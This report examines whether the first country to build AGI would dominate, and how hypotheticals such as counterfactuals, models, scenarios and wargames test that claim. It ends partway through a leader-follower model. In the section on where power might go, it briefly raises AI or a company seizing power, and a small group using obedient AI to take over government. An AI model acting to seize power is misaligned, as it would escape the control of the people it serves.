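# How hypothetical scenarios are used to study AI and shifts in global power

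## AI, power between states, and the hypotheticals used to study them

Researchers in international relations and AI policy ask how more capable AI could change which countries hold the most power. Much of their debate is about the claim that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come to dominate the others, which this report calls the first-mover claim. AGI is AI that matches human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.

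In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that Americans have come to see themselves as being in a race with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread together through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

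People study the claim through hypotheticals because they cannot test it directly. Nobody has observed a world in which one country has AGI and its rivals lack it, and history cannot be rerun with a different winner. Earlier technologies offer only loose comparisons, since steam engines and nuclear weapons did not do research to improve themselves. It may even be hard to tell when AGI has arrived. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, describe the threshold to AGI as possibly unknowable, and a few researchers maintain that AI has already crossed it.

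### What power between states means

A state has power to the extent that it can get others to do what it wants. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) takes this definition from the political scientist Joseph Nye and adds that strength is not enough if a country cannot use it to get the results it wants. Resources such as population, output and technology therefore do not amount to power by themselves. A state's institutions turn some of them into military capability, but that capability may not give the state influence over outcomes.

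A country can be strong in one of these layers and weak in another. RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a study for the US Army, gives the Soviet Union and Iraq as examples. Both ranked as significant powers on some of the usual totals, but the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to gross totals such as population and GDP for a similar reason, and would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets before comparing countries. On any of these accounts, having the most capable AI is a resource, and how much power it brings has to be assessed separately.

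A power transition occurs when one state, or group of states, replaces another as the most able to get its way. Transitions can be slow, as the one from Britain to the United States was. The American economy outgrew Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but Britain kept its leading role in world politics for decades, and the United States took over only during the two world wars, in both of which it fought on Britain's side. The first-mover claim implies much faster change, but not always a transition. If the United States builds AGI first, the claim implies that the existing ranking of states would become harder to change.

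### The five premises

The strongest versions of the claim use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to allow its holder complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage and choose not to use it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to develop superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain, will gain this advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise writes that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage".

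Both of these are claims about superintelligence, while the first-mover claim is about AGI. To get from one to the other, the leader has to turn AGI into something much stronger before anyone catches up. That step is one of five premises on which the first-mover claim rests:

1. One country gains a lead in AI that lasts.
2. AI speeds up its own improvement.
3. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals and through an economy by trade, copying, theft and learning, is slow.
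4. AI capability turns into power.
5. Rivals do not stop the leader in time.

According to the self-improvement argument, once AI systems can do most AI research, the number of human experts no longer limits progress. If chips or energy become the new limit, AI may help relax that too. The pace then depends on how good the best available AI is at research, so whoever has the best AI also moves fastest. Writers on the subject call the result an intelligence explosion. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that, from this point, the leader's advantage "can only grow".

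A growing lead in AI can mean a growing difference in capability or a growing ratio. Suppose both sides double their capability every six months and one is six months ahead. The leader is then always twice as capable as its rival. The difference between them grows, but the ratio stays the same, and the rival reaches every milestone six months later. For the ratio to grow as well, the leader must improve at a faster rate than its rival, which is a stronger assumption than starting from a higher base. Whether a constant six-month lead is enough for dominance depends on what the leader can do in that time.

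The spread of AI capabilities between states, however, can narrow a leader's advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that at current levels of cybersecurity, companies cannot prevent other states from stealing their models, which spares those states from repeating the research. They also report the sceptical view that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would slow the leader and let followers catch up.

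Some of these premises are more necessary than others. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks when an economic lead becomes so self-reinforcing that a rival can no longer catch up. He finds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is sufficient but not required, because wide deployment can produce data that improve the technology, and profits can pay for hardware that the follower cannot match.

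A state with a lasting lead in AI would still have to turn it into power. Winning the race to AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, because the AI must do particular valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. The sharpest dispute is over nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage even against a nuclear deterrent, with better sensors and mass-produced interceptors defeating an enemy's missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI will give no state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, because nobody can rehearse either one in the real world and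 the other side can use decoys, randomise its movements and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, a country could be far richer and better armed than its nuclear rival and still be unable to invade it safely, which would be a large advantage but well short of the one Bostrom describes.

Finally, rivals have time to act while the leader is still pulling ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that if the United States began clearly to pull away, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could. Sabotage is a less drastic option than preventive war, meaning a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could motivate an attack even if the breakthrough is a technical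 fantasy. Even a false first-mover claim could therefore lead to war if enough leaders believed it.

A person can consistently find each of the five premises likely and the conclusion unlikely. For example, someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all five together about 33 per cent. The conclusion's probability could be higher, because Sytsma's routes avoid one of the premises.

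### Where else power might go

Those who reject the first-mover claim do not agree on what would happen instead.

Some expect power to spread. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Fearon considers a darker kind of spread, in which AGI puts biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups.

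Power could also go to a challenger that starts from behind. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote a scenario in which three Chinese organisations announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. The experts they consulted thought this highly unlikely, but they thought China might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its industries and weapons, which would be a way to gain power without being first.

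The winner may not be a state. By Segal's figures, private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand the technology better than their regulators do, and a company that reached superintelligence might use it to seize power. The AI might also seize power for itself. The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can keep it under control, and Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point where it differs from what they call the extinction doctrine. The two doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about who will end up in charge. None of the five premises covers this, so the first-mover claim also depends on the country keeping control of its AI.

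The remaining possibility is that the balance of power hardly changes. AI might automate much work and make many people richer without giving any one state the means to prevail over the rest. Progress in AI might also stall. The five scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

### Five kinds of hypothetical

The hypotheticals in this debate differ in what their makers assume, what they try to find out, and who works out the answer.

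| Kind | What its makers stipulate | What they try to find out | Who works it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | One case, pared down to the features that matter | Whether a claim holds in that case | The author, and any reader who cares to check |
| Formal model | Equations or payoffs, with starting values | What follows from them | Mathematics, often with a computer |
| Written scenario | A starting point and some driving forces | How events might unfold | The author, sometimes with expert critics |
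| Forecast | A question, a date and a rule for settling the answer | How probable each answer is | Forecasters or a panel of experts |
| Wargame | A crisis, a set of roles and some rules | What people decide, and what comes of it | The players and a referee |

The difference between what a model assumes and what it finds matters most when the first-mover claim itself is in question, as two formal models show. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the claim by giving the country that comes second in the race to AGI a payoff of about zero. Such a model may help explain a good deal about how states behave if they believe the claim, but it cannot support the claim. Sytsma leaves the question open. He models the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware under thousands of different settings, and finds that the gaps close in some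 and widen without end in others. He does assume that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

In practice, these kinds of hypothetical overlap. The CNAS report assumes that AGI exists or is about to, then reasons from the history of US-China rivalry, so it is a long thought experiment that partly resembles a scenario. A wargame usually opens with a written scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants receive an account of a national crisis and discuss its implications in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. Forecasts can be as simple as a survey question about when AGI will arrive, though the answer doesn't establish who would gain from it. In 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI experts put the chance that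 AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent, and many would now move that date forward by a decade or more.

Take a single question: what if one country reaches AGI six months before anyone else?

In a thought experiment, the author keeps everything else about the two countries equal and asks what the leading country could do in those six months that its rival could not prevent or later undo. If there is no good answer, the claim fails for a lead of that size.

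A modeller treats the six-month lead as the starting gap. If feedback widens the gap by 5 per cent a month while diffusion closes it by 8 per cent, the lead gradually disappears, but it grows if the two rates are reversed.

A scenario writer has to decide what happens during the six months, such as whether the leader announces what it has or hides it, when the rival finds out, and which ally asks for access first.

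Forecasters need outcomes they can check later. For example, they might estimate the probability that a country with such a lead will produce more than half of the world's output ten years later.

In a wargame, one team learns in the first hour that it is ahead in AI, and another learns or wrongly suspects that it is behind. The organisers then watch to see whether any team offers a deal, steals a rival's model or orders an attack.

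There are five main views of what hypotheticals about AI and state power are good for. These views may conflict, and it is not obvious which of them should count as evidence about the real world. On one view, a hypothetical is an argument, only as good as its premises and reasoning. Planners more often treat scenarios as preparation, which is useful if it improves decisions, whether or not the events occur. Others want forecasts with probabilities that someone can score, and those who run wargames hope to learn how decision-makers would behave under pressure. Critics regard the whole practice as a source of error, because a vivid story about an AI race can make the race seem more likely than it is.

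## The view that a hypothetical is an argument, and the tests it must pass

Imagining a country with AGI produces no new observations, so it is not obvious how it could teach anyone about power. Philosophers of science have debated the same puzzle in physics, where some famous results came from thought experiments.

The usual example is Galileo's case against Aristotle, who held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined a cannon ball tied to a musket ball. The pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster. But the musket ball, being lighter, should slow the cannon ball down, so the pair should also fall more slowly. The pair cannot do both, and Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed.

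James Robert Brown's *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* treats Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies as a rare case of knowledge of nature that does not come from the senses. Galileo used no new data to move from Aristotle's theory to his own. The result is not a truth of logic either, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and tying two red things together does not make anything redder. Brown suggests that the mind can grasp some laws of nature directly, much as the logician Kurt Gödel thought it perceives mathematical objects.

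John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. He argues that pure thought can only transform what people already know, so anything a thought experiment teaches about the world must come from its premises, including unstated ones. Galileo's argument has an unstated premise. The contradiction refutes Aristotle's rule, but equal speeds follow only if nothing except weight could affect the fall, which isn't true in air. Brown himself notes that a cannon ball lands before a musket ball in air, and that a tied pair would fall at a speed somewhere in between. Brown accepts that intuitions can err, but the way to find out why this one errs in air is to look for the missing premise, which is Norton's method.

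Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, gave another account in his 1964 essay *A Function for Thought Experiments*. He thought that imagined cases can expose conflicts within a concept that people overlook as long as those conflicts don't arise in ordinary life. Aristotle's idea of speed, for example, combined how fast a body is moving at one moment with how long it takes over a whole journey, and Galileo described cases in which one body is faster by the first measure but not by the second. The tied balls raise a similar difficulty, because Aristotle's rule gives different answers depending on whether they count as one body or two.

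Norton's account is more useful here, because few people would claim to perceive the laws of geopolitics directly. Kuhn's is a reason to be careful with words such as "AGI". Norton also points out that thought experiments can come in pairs with opposite results. For example, if an engineer doubles the size of a helicopter rotor and halves its speed, its lift stays the same. If the engineer repeats this without end, the result is an infinite rotor that produces lift while standing still. But a rotor standing still has no lift at any size, so an infinite one should have none either. At least one of the arguments must contain a false premise or a bad step.

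Aschenbrenner and Fearon present such a pair in their disagreement over whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Both outcomes are easy to imagine, and choosing between them requires examining their premises.

### Why international relations needs hypotheticals

Long before he wrote about AGI, Fearon explained why political science needs imagined cases. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), he argues that researchers who cannot run an experiment have only two ways to check whether one thing caused another. They can compare actual cases in which the supposed cause was present with actual cases in which it was absent. Or they can make a counterfactual claim by imagining that the cause was absent and asking whether the outcome would still have occurred.

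A single event gives the first method too little data. Fearon defines the statistical term "degrees of freedom" as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. A study of one war and one proposed cause has minus one degrees of freedom, so the researcher has to add cases, real or imaginary.

Fearon illustrates this with the origins of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed a "cult of the offensive", European leaders' belief that striking first would bring great advantages. To support this, he imagined the crisis of 1914 with leaders who understood how strong the defence was. They would have felt less pressure to mobilise first and had more time to correct mistakes, and Austria's quarrel with Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan objected that Van Evera had left out the drawbacks of purely defensive armies, which could not have made credible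 threats on behalf of allies. Their disagreement about what caused the war now depended on which imagined version of 1914 was more believable.

Such a claim rests on general principles (here, that leaders act rationally on their beliefs) and known facts. Fearon quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called a counterfactual a "condensed or incomplete argument". Norton says something similar about physics.

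### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

If imagined cases are unavoidable, people will be tempted to invent ones that suit them. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls these "counterfactuals of convenience" and notes that people have long used them. The Roman historian Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost a war against Rome, and some scholars read this as a veiled attack on the idea that great men make history.

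In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Belkin propose six criteria for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. They call the imagined change the antecedent and its supposed result the consequent.

1. Clarity. The author should specify both the antecedent and the consequent, and change one cause at a time.
2. Logical consistency, or "cotenability". The principles that connect the antecedent to the consequent must be compatible with each other and with the antecedent. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because someone would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society capable of building cars early would have built railways too.
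3. Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule. The antecedent should alter as few well-established facts as possible, which excludes questions about what Napoleon would have done with missiles.
4. Theoretical consistency. The connecting principles should agree with well-established theories.
5. Statistical consistency. They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Projectability. They should have testable implications for other cases, and those implications should hold up. The aim is to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a person who owns only Adidas shirts, which would stop being true as soon as a friend gave them a Nike one.

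Virmajoki objects to one reading of the second criterion. If a car hit a wall at 100 kilometres an hour and someone says that nobody would have been hurt at 40, it makes no sense to reply that the events leading up to the crash ruled out a speed of 40. The useful procedure is to change the speed, keep the laws of physics the same and see what follows. Elster's objection to Fogel still holds, because Fogel's own supporting principle implies that the railways would have existed anyway.

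### Lebow's objections

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, thinks that several of these criteria presuppose a better science of politics than exists. He sees no generally accepted theories in international relations, so a requirement to agree with established theory leaves each school of thought to apply its own. Existing theories are mostly about structure, such as the number of great powers and the strength of each, which small edits to history do not change. To speed up Britain's decline relative to Germany in the nineteenth century, a historian would probably have to rewrite the economic development and class structure of both countries. The fourth criterion therefore tends to conflict with the third.

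Lebow allows that a small change might alter the ranking of states if it came early enough. *The Lead Economy Sequence in World Politics* uses this approach to test a history of economic leadership from Song China to the United States, by imagining small changes at its turning points. But the further back the change, the harder it is to say what else would have been different.

Lebow distinguishes two kinds of imagined world. A plausible world is one that readers can accept as having nearly happened. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car happened to stop in front of his assassin after the procession took a wrong turn, so a world in which he survived Sarajevo requires only that his driver keep to the route. A miracle world, a term Lebow credits to Fearon, breaks with what was plausible or even possible. John Mueller's world without nuclear weapons is a miracle world because it would require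 changing a century of science and politics. Mueller used it to argue that the superpowers would have stayed at peace anyway, because they remembered the Second World War and were broadly satisfied with what they had. Lebow thinks miracle worlds are useful if they make people consider a question they would otherwise have missed, and he exempts them from real-world tests.

Plausible worlds also have problems. Lebow constructs a chain of events in which Mozart lives to 65, founds a new artistic style, weakens Romanticism and so prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the five premises of the first-mover claim, so a chain of five steps at 50 per cent each has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. Changes can have side effects. A President Nixon might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but he might also have sent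 American forces to overthrow Castro in 1961, in which case the missiles would not have been there. Events can also return to their old course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon if the Spanish Armada had conquered it in 1588.

Lebow's own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity, cotenability and the minimal-rewrite rule, but for theoretical consistency he asks only that researchers say which theories they rely on. He drops the statistical and projectability tests. His new criteria ask researchers to check that whatever makes the antecedent possible does not also undermine it, multiply the probabilities of the steps in the chain, trace the most important side effects, and consider what might later undo the result. He says the eight criteria will weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones. Levy's later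 criteria are similar but put more emphasis on short-term predictions and on testing each counterfactual against its competitors.

### When the hypothetical concerns the future

Historians who imagine Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car taking a different route know which route it actually took, so they can try to change as little of the record as possible. Scenarios set in 2030 have no such record to follow. The nearest substitute is to start from the present and depart from expected trends no more than necessary, but people who expect different trends will disagree about which departures are small.

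It also becomes harder to say how the antecedent came about. Virmajoki imagines a kitchen without oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is bread for breakfast. Virmajoki's solution is to remove the oatmeal and leave the rest of the kitchen as it was. With AGI, nobody knows what the rest of the situation would be. A country that got ahead through a secret algorithm might have few chips to run it on but would take its rivals by surprise, while one that got ahead by building enormous data centres would have plenty of chips, but its rivals would have seen the construction.

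A hypothetical's antecedent may also be impossible in practice. If theft always let rivals catch up within weeks, nobody could hold a one-year lead. A scenario that assumed such a lead could still be instructive, but it would be a poor basis for planning. A self-contradictory antecedent is worse because, in the philosopher David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals, any conclusion follows from it, including both that the leader could disarm its rivals and that it could not.

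Poor definitions cause subtler problems. If people refuse to call a system AGI until it has made its owner dominant, they make the first-mover claim true by definition. Kuhn's warning also applies, because "AGI" covers many abilities and the term is clear only if they arrive together. If one country is first to automate programming and another is first to automate factories, there may be no answer to who got AGI first.

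Finally, the people in a hypothetical about the future can read it and respond. Lebow, following Max Weber, holds in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009) that regularities in social behaviour last only until the people involved recognise them. A government that hears its missiles may become vulnerable to AGI can start moving them now, whereas the rulers of 1914 cannot react to Van Evera's work.

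### A worked example: disarming a rival

One claim is that if one country had AGI a year before any other, it could disarm its rivals. This is one way a lead in AI could become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

The claim fails the test of clarity. Having AGI might mean having one working model in a laboratory or running millions of copies. A rival might be North Korea or Russia. Disarming a rival might mean destroying all its nuclear weapons or only enough that the leader no longer fears retaliation. "Could" might mean a 10 per cent chance or a 99 per cent one. Stipulating what each term means would fix this, though each choice narrows the claim.

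Cotenability is a more serious problem. The claim depends on a principle such as "AGI lets a country invent and build new weapons within months", and also on rivals leaving their forces as they are. But factories, launch sites and new satellites are visible, and a rival that saw them would have reason to disperse its weapons or put them on higher alert. The rival would also have AI only a year behind the leader's. If AI just short of AGI is already a very good engineer, the same principle implies that the rival could quickly build countermeasures, much as the assumptions that gave Fogel early engines also implied railways. To repair the claim, the author has to make the programme secret or explain why the rival's response would come too late.

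The antecedent does fairly well on the test that replaces the minimal-rewrite rule. Some country will probably be first to AGI, and a one-year lead would not be a large departure from the present. The consequent does less well because it requires new weapons, their mass production and a successful attack, all within that same year.

According to nuclear deterrence theory, the theory most relevant to the fourth criterion, a state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. A disarming strike therefore has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 mobile launchers and the leader can destroy each one with 99 per cent reliability. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leader would need about 99.95 per cent reliability per launcher.

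However, independence is also a premise. A flaw in the leader's sensors could spare dozens of launchers at once, and a cyberattack that blocked launch orders could disable all 200. A supporter of the claim would do better to rely on such an attack than on hunting launchers one by one, but would then have to show that the rival has no backup way to give the order.

Statistics are little help. No country has ever disarmed a nuclear-armed rival by force, but there have been too few opportunities for this to prove much. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but this is a single case and an imperfect analogy. Major weapons have usually taken many years to develop, but a believer in AGI will say this was only because humans did the engineering. In Tetlock and Belkin's terms, the believer is calling the pattern an accidental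 generalisation.

That dispute can be tested in part, because the claim's connecting principles have implications that people can check. In that respect, the claim meets the sixth criterion. If AI greatly shortens weapons development, weaker AI should already be shortening some of it. If AI will make submarines easy to find, a navy can check whether its own systems are getting better at finding its own submarines. Virmajoki doubts that such tests can eliminate bad theories, because a failed prediction may be due to an auxiliary assumption, and people have to prepare for the future before they have all the results. Both points are fair, but for a claim about AGI, the sixth criterion is the only one that requires new evidence, so Lebow's decision to drop it looks like a mistake.

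A repaired version might be that if one country alone had, for twelve months, AI that could do the work of its best weapons engineers and hackers on a large scale, and if a rival with a small nuclear force did not find out until too late, the leader would have a good chance of disabling that force before the rival could use it. This version is much clearer and has no obvious contradiction, but it is far weaker than the first-mover claim, which requires success against large, well-hidden forces whose owners are watching. Lebow's last criterion raises a further difficulty, because the leader would also have to be able to stop the defeated state from rebuilding.

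### What such an argument can settle

Arguments of this kind are useful for exposing inconsistency. Some people believe both that China could steal any American model within weeks and that whichever country builds AGI first will dominate for good. If they imagine the month after an American breakthrough, they will have to give up one of these beliefs or explain how the lead would survive the theft. The same exercise can reveal a hidden premise, as the disarmament example did with the assumption that rivals would stand still.

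A single coherent scenario can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who claims that no country could ever disarm a nuclear-armed state has to explain what is wrong with the repaired version of the scenario, not just say that it is unlikely.

But the argument cannot establish how likely the case is. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all of its premises together, but the probabilities of the premises have to come from outside the argument. Fearon notes that researchers who compare many actual cases can estimate their risk of error, while those who rely on an imagined case have no formal measure of it. Adding detail does not help and may mislead, since experiments by Tetlock and Lebow found that experts saw events as less inevitable once someone had spelled out the alternatives. Estimating the probability of a disarming strike would require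 a forecast, preferably of smaller steps along the way, so that others can score it before the strike is possible.

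## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country would have less need to disarm its rivals if its economy grew so large that theirs hardly mattered. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a thought experiment published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside the chance that rivals would use force to stop it, and he says his conclusions are tentative.

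### How a lead in size can feed on itself

Economic growth has recently been roughly exponential, with economies doubling in size about every 30 years. As with two rivals' AI capabilities, the ratio between two economies stays the same if both grow at the same exponential rate, even at 20 per cent a year.

The relative sizes of economies change if an economy grows faster as it gets bigger. Davidson thinks AGI could have this effect. At present a country cannot turn its profits directly into more workers. With AGI and good robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers.

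According to the review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, machines that could do all production, including making more machines, would greatly raise growth. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own. If machines copy themselves at a fixed rate and nothing else improves, the economy grows fast but at a constant rate, and countries' shares stay the same. For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve so that each generation of machines builds the next more quickly. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

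To show what acceleration would do, he uses this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is the same constant for every country. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. When t reaches 1/(k·Y₀), the bottom of the fraction is zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the formula can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

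Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and the larger one initially grows at 3 per cent a year. Its output would become infinite after about 33 years.

| Share of that time elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 50% (year 17) | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6% |
| 90% (year 30) | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
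| 99% (year 33) | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

The leader gains only seven percentage points in the first half of the period and most of the rest in the last few years. The follower is on the same curve as the leader, about 17 years behind, so in year 17 it produces the 60 units that the leader produced at the start. This lag stays constant, but the amount the leader grows in 17 years keeps increasing.

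The leader could therefore dominate even if growth stayed finite. If both economies eventually settled at one doubling every two years, the 17-year lag would put the leader more than eight doublings ahead, making its economy over 300 times as large. Davidson also estimates that the leader would need to double its economy every couple of years to dominate. He finds it plausible that an economy at the limits of technology could double in weeks.

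The formula does not include which country builds AGI first. The larger economy pulls ahead even if both countries get AGI on the same day. Being first helps only if it makes a country larger or lets it start accelerating sooner.

### What the leader would have to do

The formula assumes that each country grows in isolation, but countries trade, so Davidson expects growth to depend on the size of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another but not with it, they would start with about 75 per cent of world output and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, the leader needs more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade with the other countries and still grow faster than them, which would also give it a strong bargaining position.

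Davidson thinks one country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if US output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach about 70 per cent. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's rise took four centuries, from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and left it far below half.

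An alliance could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single country could, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. The United States produces about 25 per cent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. The bloc would lose its majority if Canada alone left.

Even a country with more than half of world output could not make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would leave their shares unchanged, so a leader with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the others. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a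 trade deal that lets the leader avoid the losses and stay ahead. If economies are doubling every year or every week by then, the leader may also consider a short setback worth accepting.

This reply works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, then loses two-thirds of its production while the other countries lose half of theirs. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the original total, and the leader no longer has a majority. A bloc that controls a bottleneck, such as ASML's machines, could well lose less than its rival.

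Davidson worries most about the objection that technology would spread to other countries. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own on its answers, and a rival that obtains one robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

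The leading country's own companies would spread much of the growth abroad. AI supplies mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson pictures American AI systems instructing workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany, and so on. Each American company profits from such deals, but the United States gives up part of its future share of world output.

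A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many of these sales and accept lower output in the short run. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

In a very fast take-off, ordinary copying could be too slow to matter, but only if the follower's AI is far worse than the leader's and stays that way long enough for the leader to build up its industry. If AI makes the leader's engineers a hundred times faster and the follower's engineers still work at human speed, each product will be obsolete by the time the follower has copied it. However, the follower may also have AI, either its own slightly older models or models bought from the leader, and these would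 speed up copying too.

A successful bloc might also split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may prefer not to join the first bloc.

Davidson suggests several reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises to one another, or share an ideology that gives no smaller group a reason to break away. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from splitting off. He finds a shared ideology and a common government the most convincing reasons. However, no single country has a majority today, and an alliance would have to rely on ideology or promises because it has no common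 government.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of the world's output because its technology is better. Once technology reaches its limits, other countries will catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it will keep its advantage. This example assumes the country is already far ahead. To get that far ahead through space, a country with 60 per cent of output would have to take much more than 60 per cent of the resources, perhaps because whoever arrives first can keep the others out. Davidson leaves open whether that is likely.

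Overall, Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc that it leads, below 90 per cent of world output. He thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, although he considers this unlikely. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If its machines doubled in number every month, its capital would grow to $512 trillion by the end of that period. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after AGI, when he expects physical capital to double about once a year. He later added that the relevant AI is the more capable kind that would exist after an intelligence explosion in software, which makes the scenario more plausible.

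### A model of leaders and followers

Davidson's argument depends on whether the leader's feedback is stronger than diffusion. Sytsma's RAND model of decisive economic advantage compares the two directly. It has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and it tracks four gaps between them:

- x, how much better the leader's AI technology is
- z, how much more AI the leader puts to work in its economy
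- h, how much more hardware it has to run that AI
- y, how much higher its income per person is

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the first three gaps change each year as follows:

- change in x = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)
- change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
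- change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

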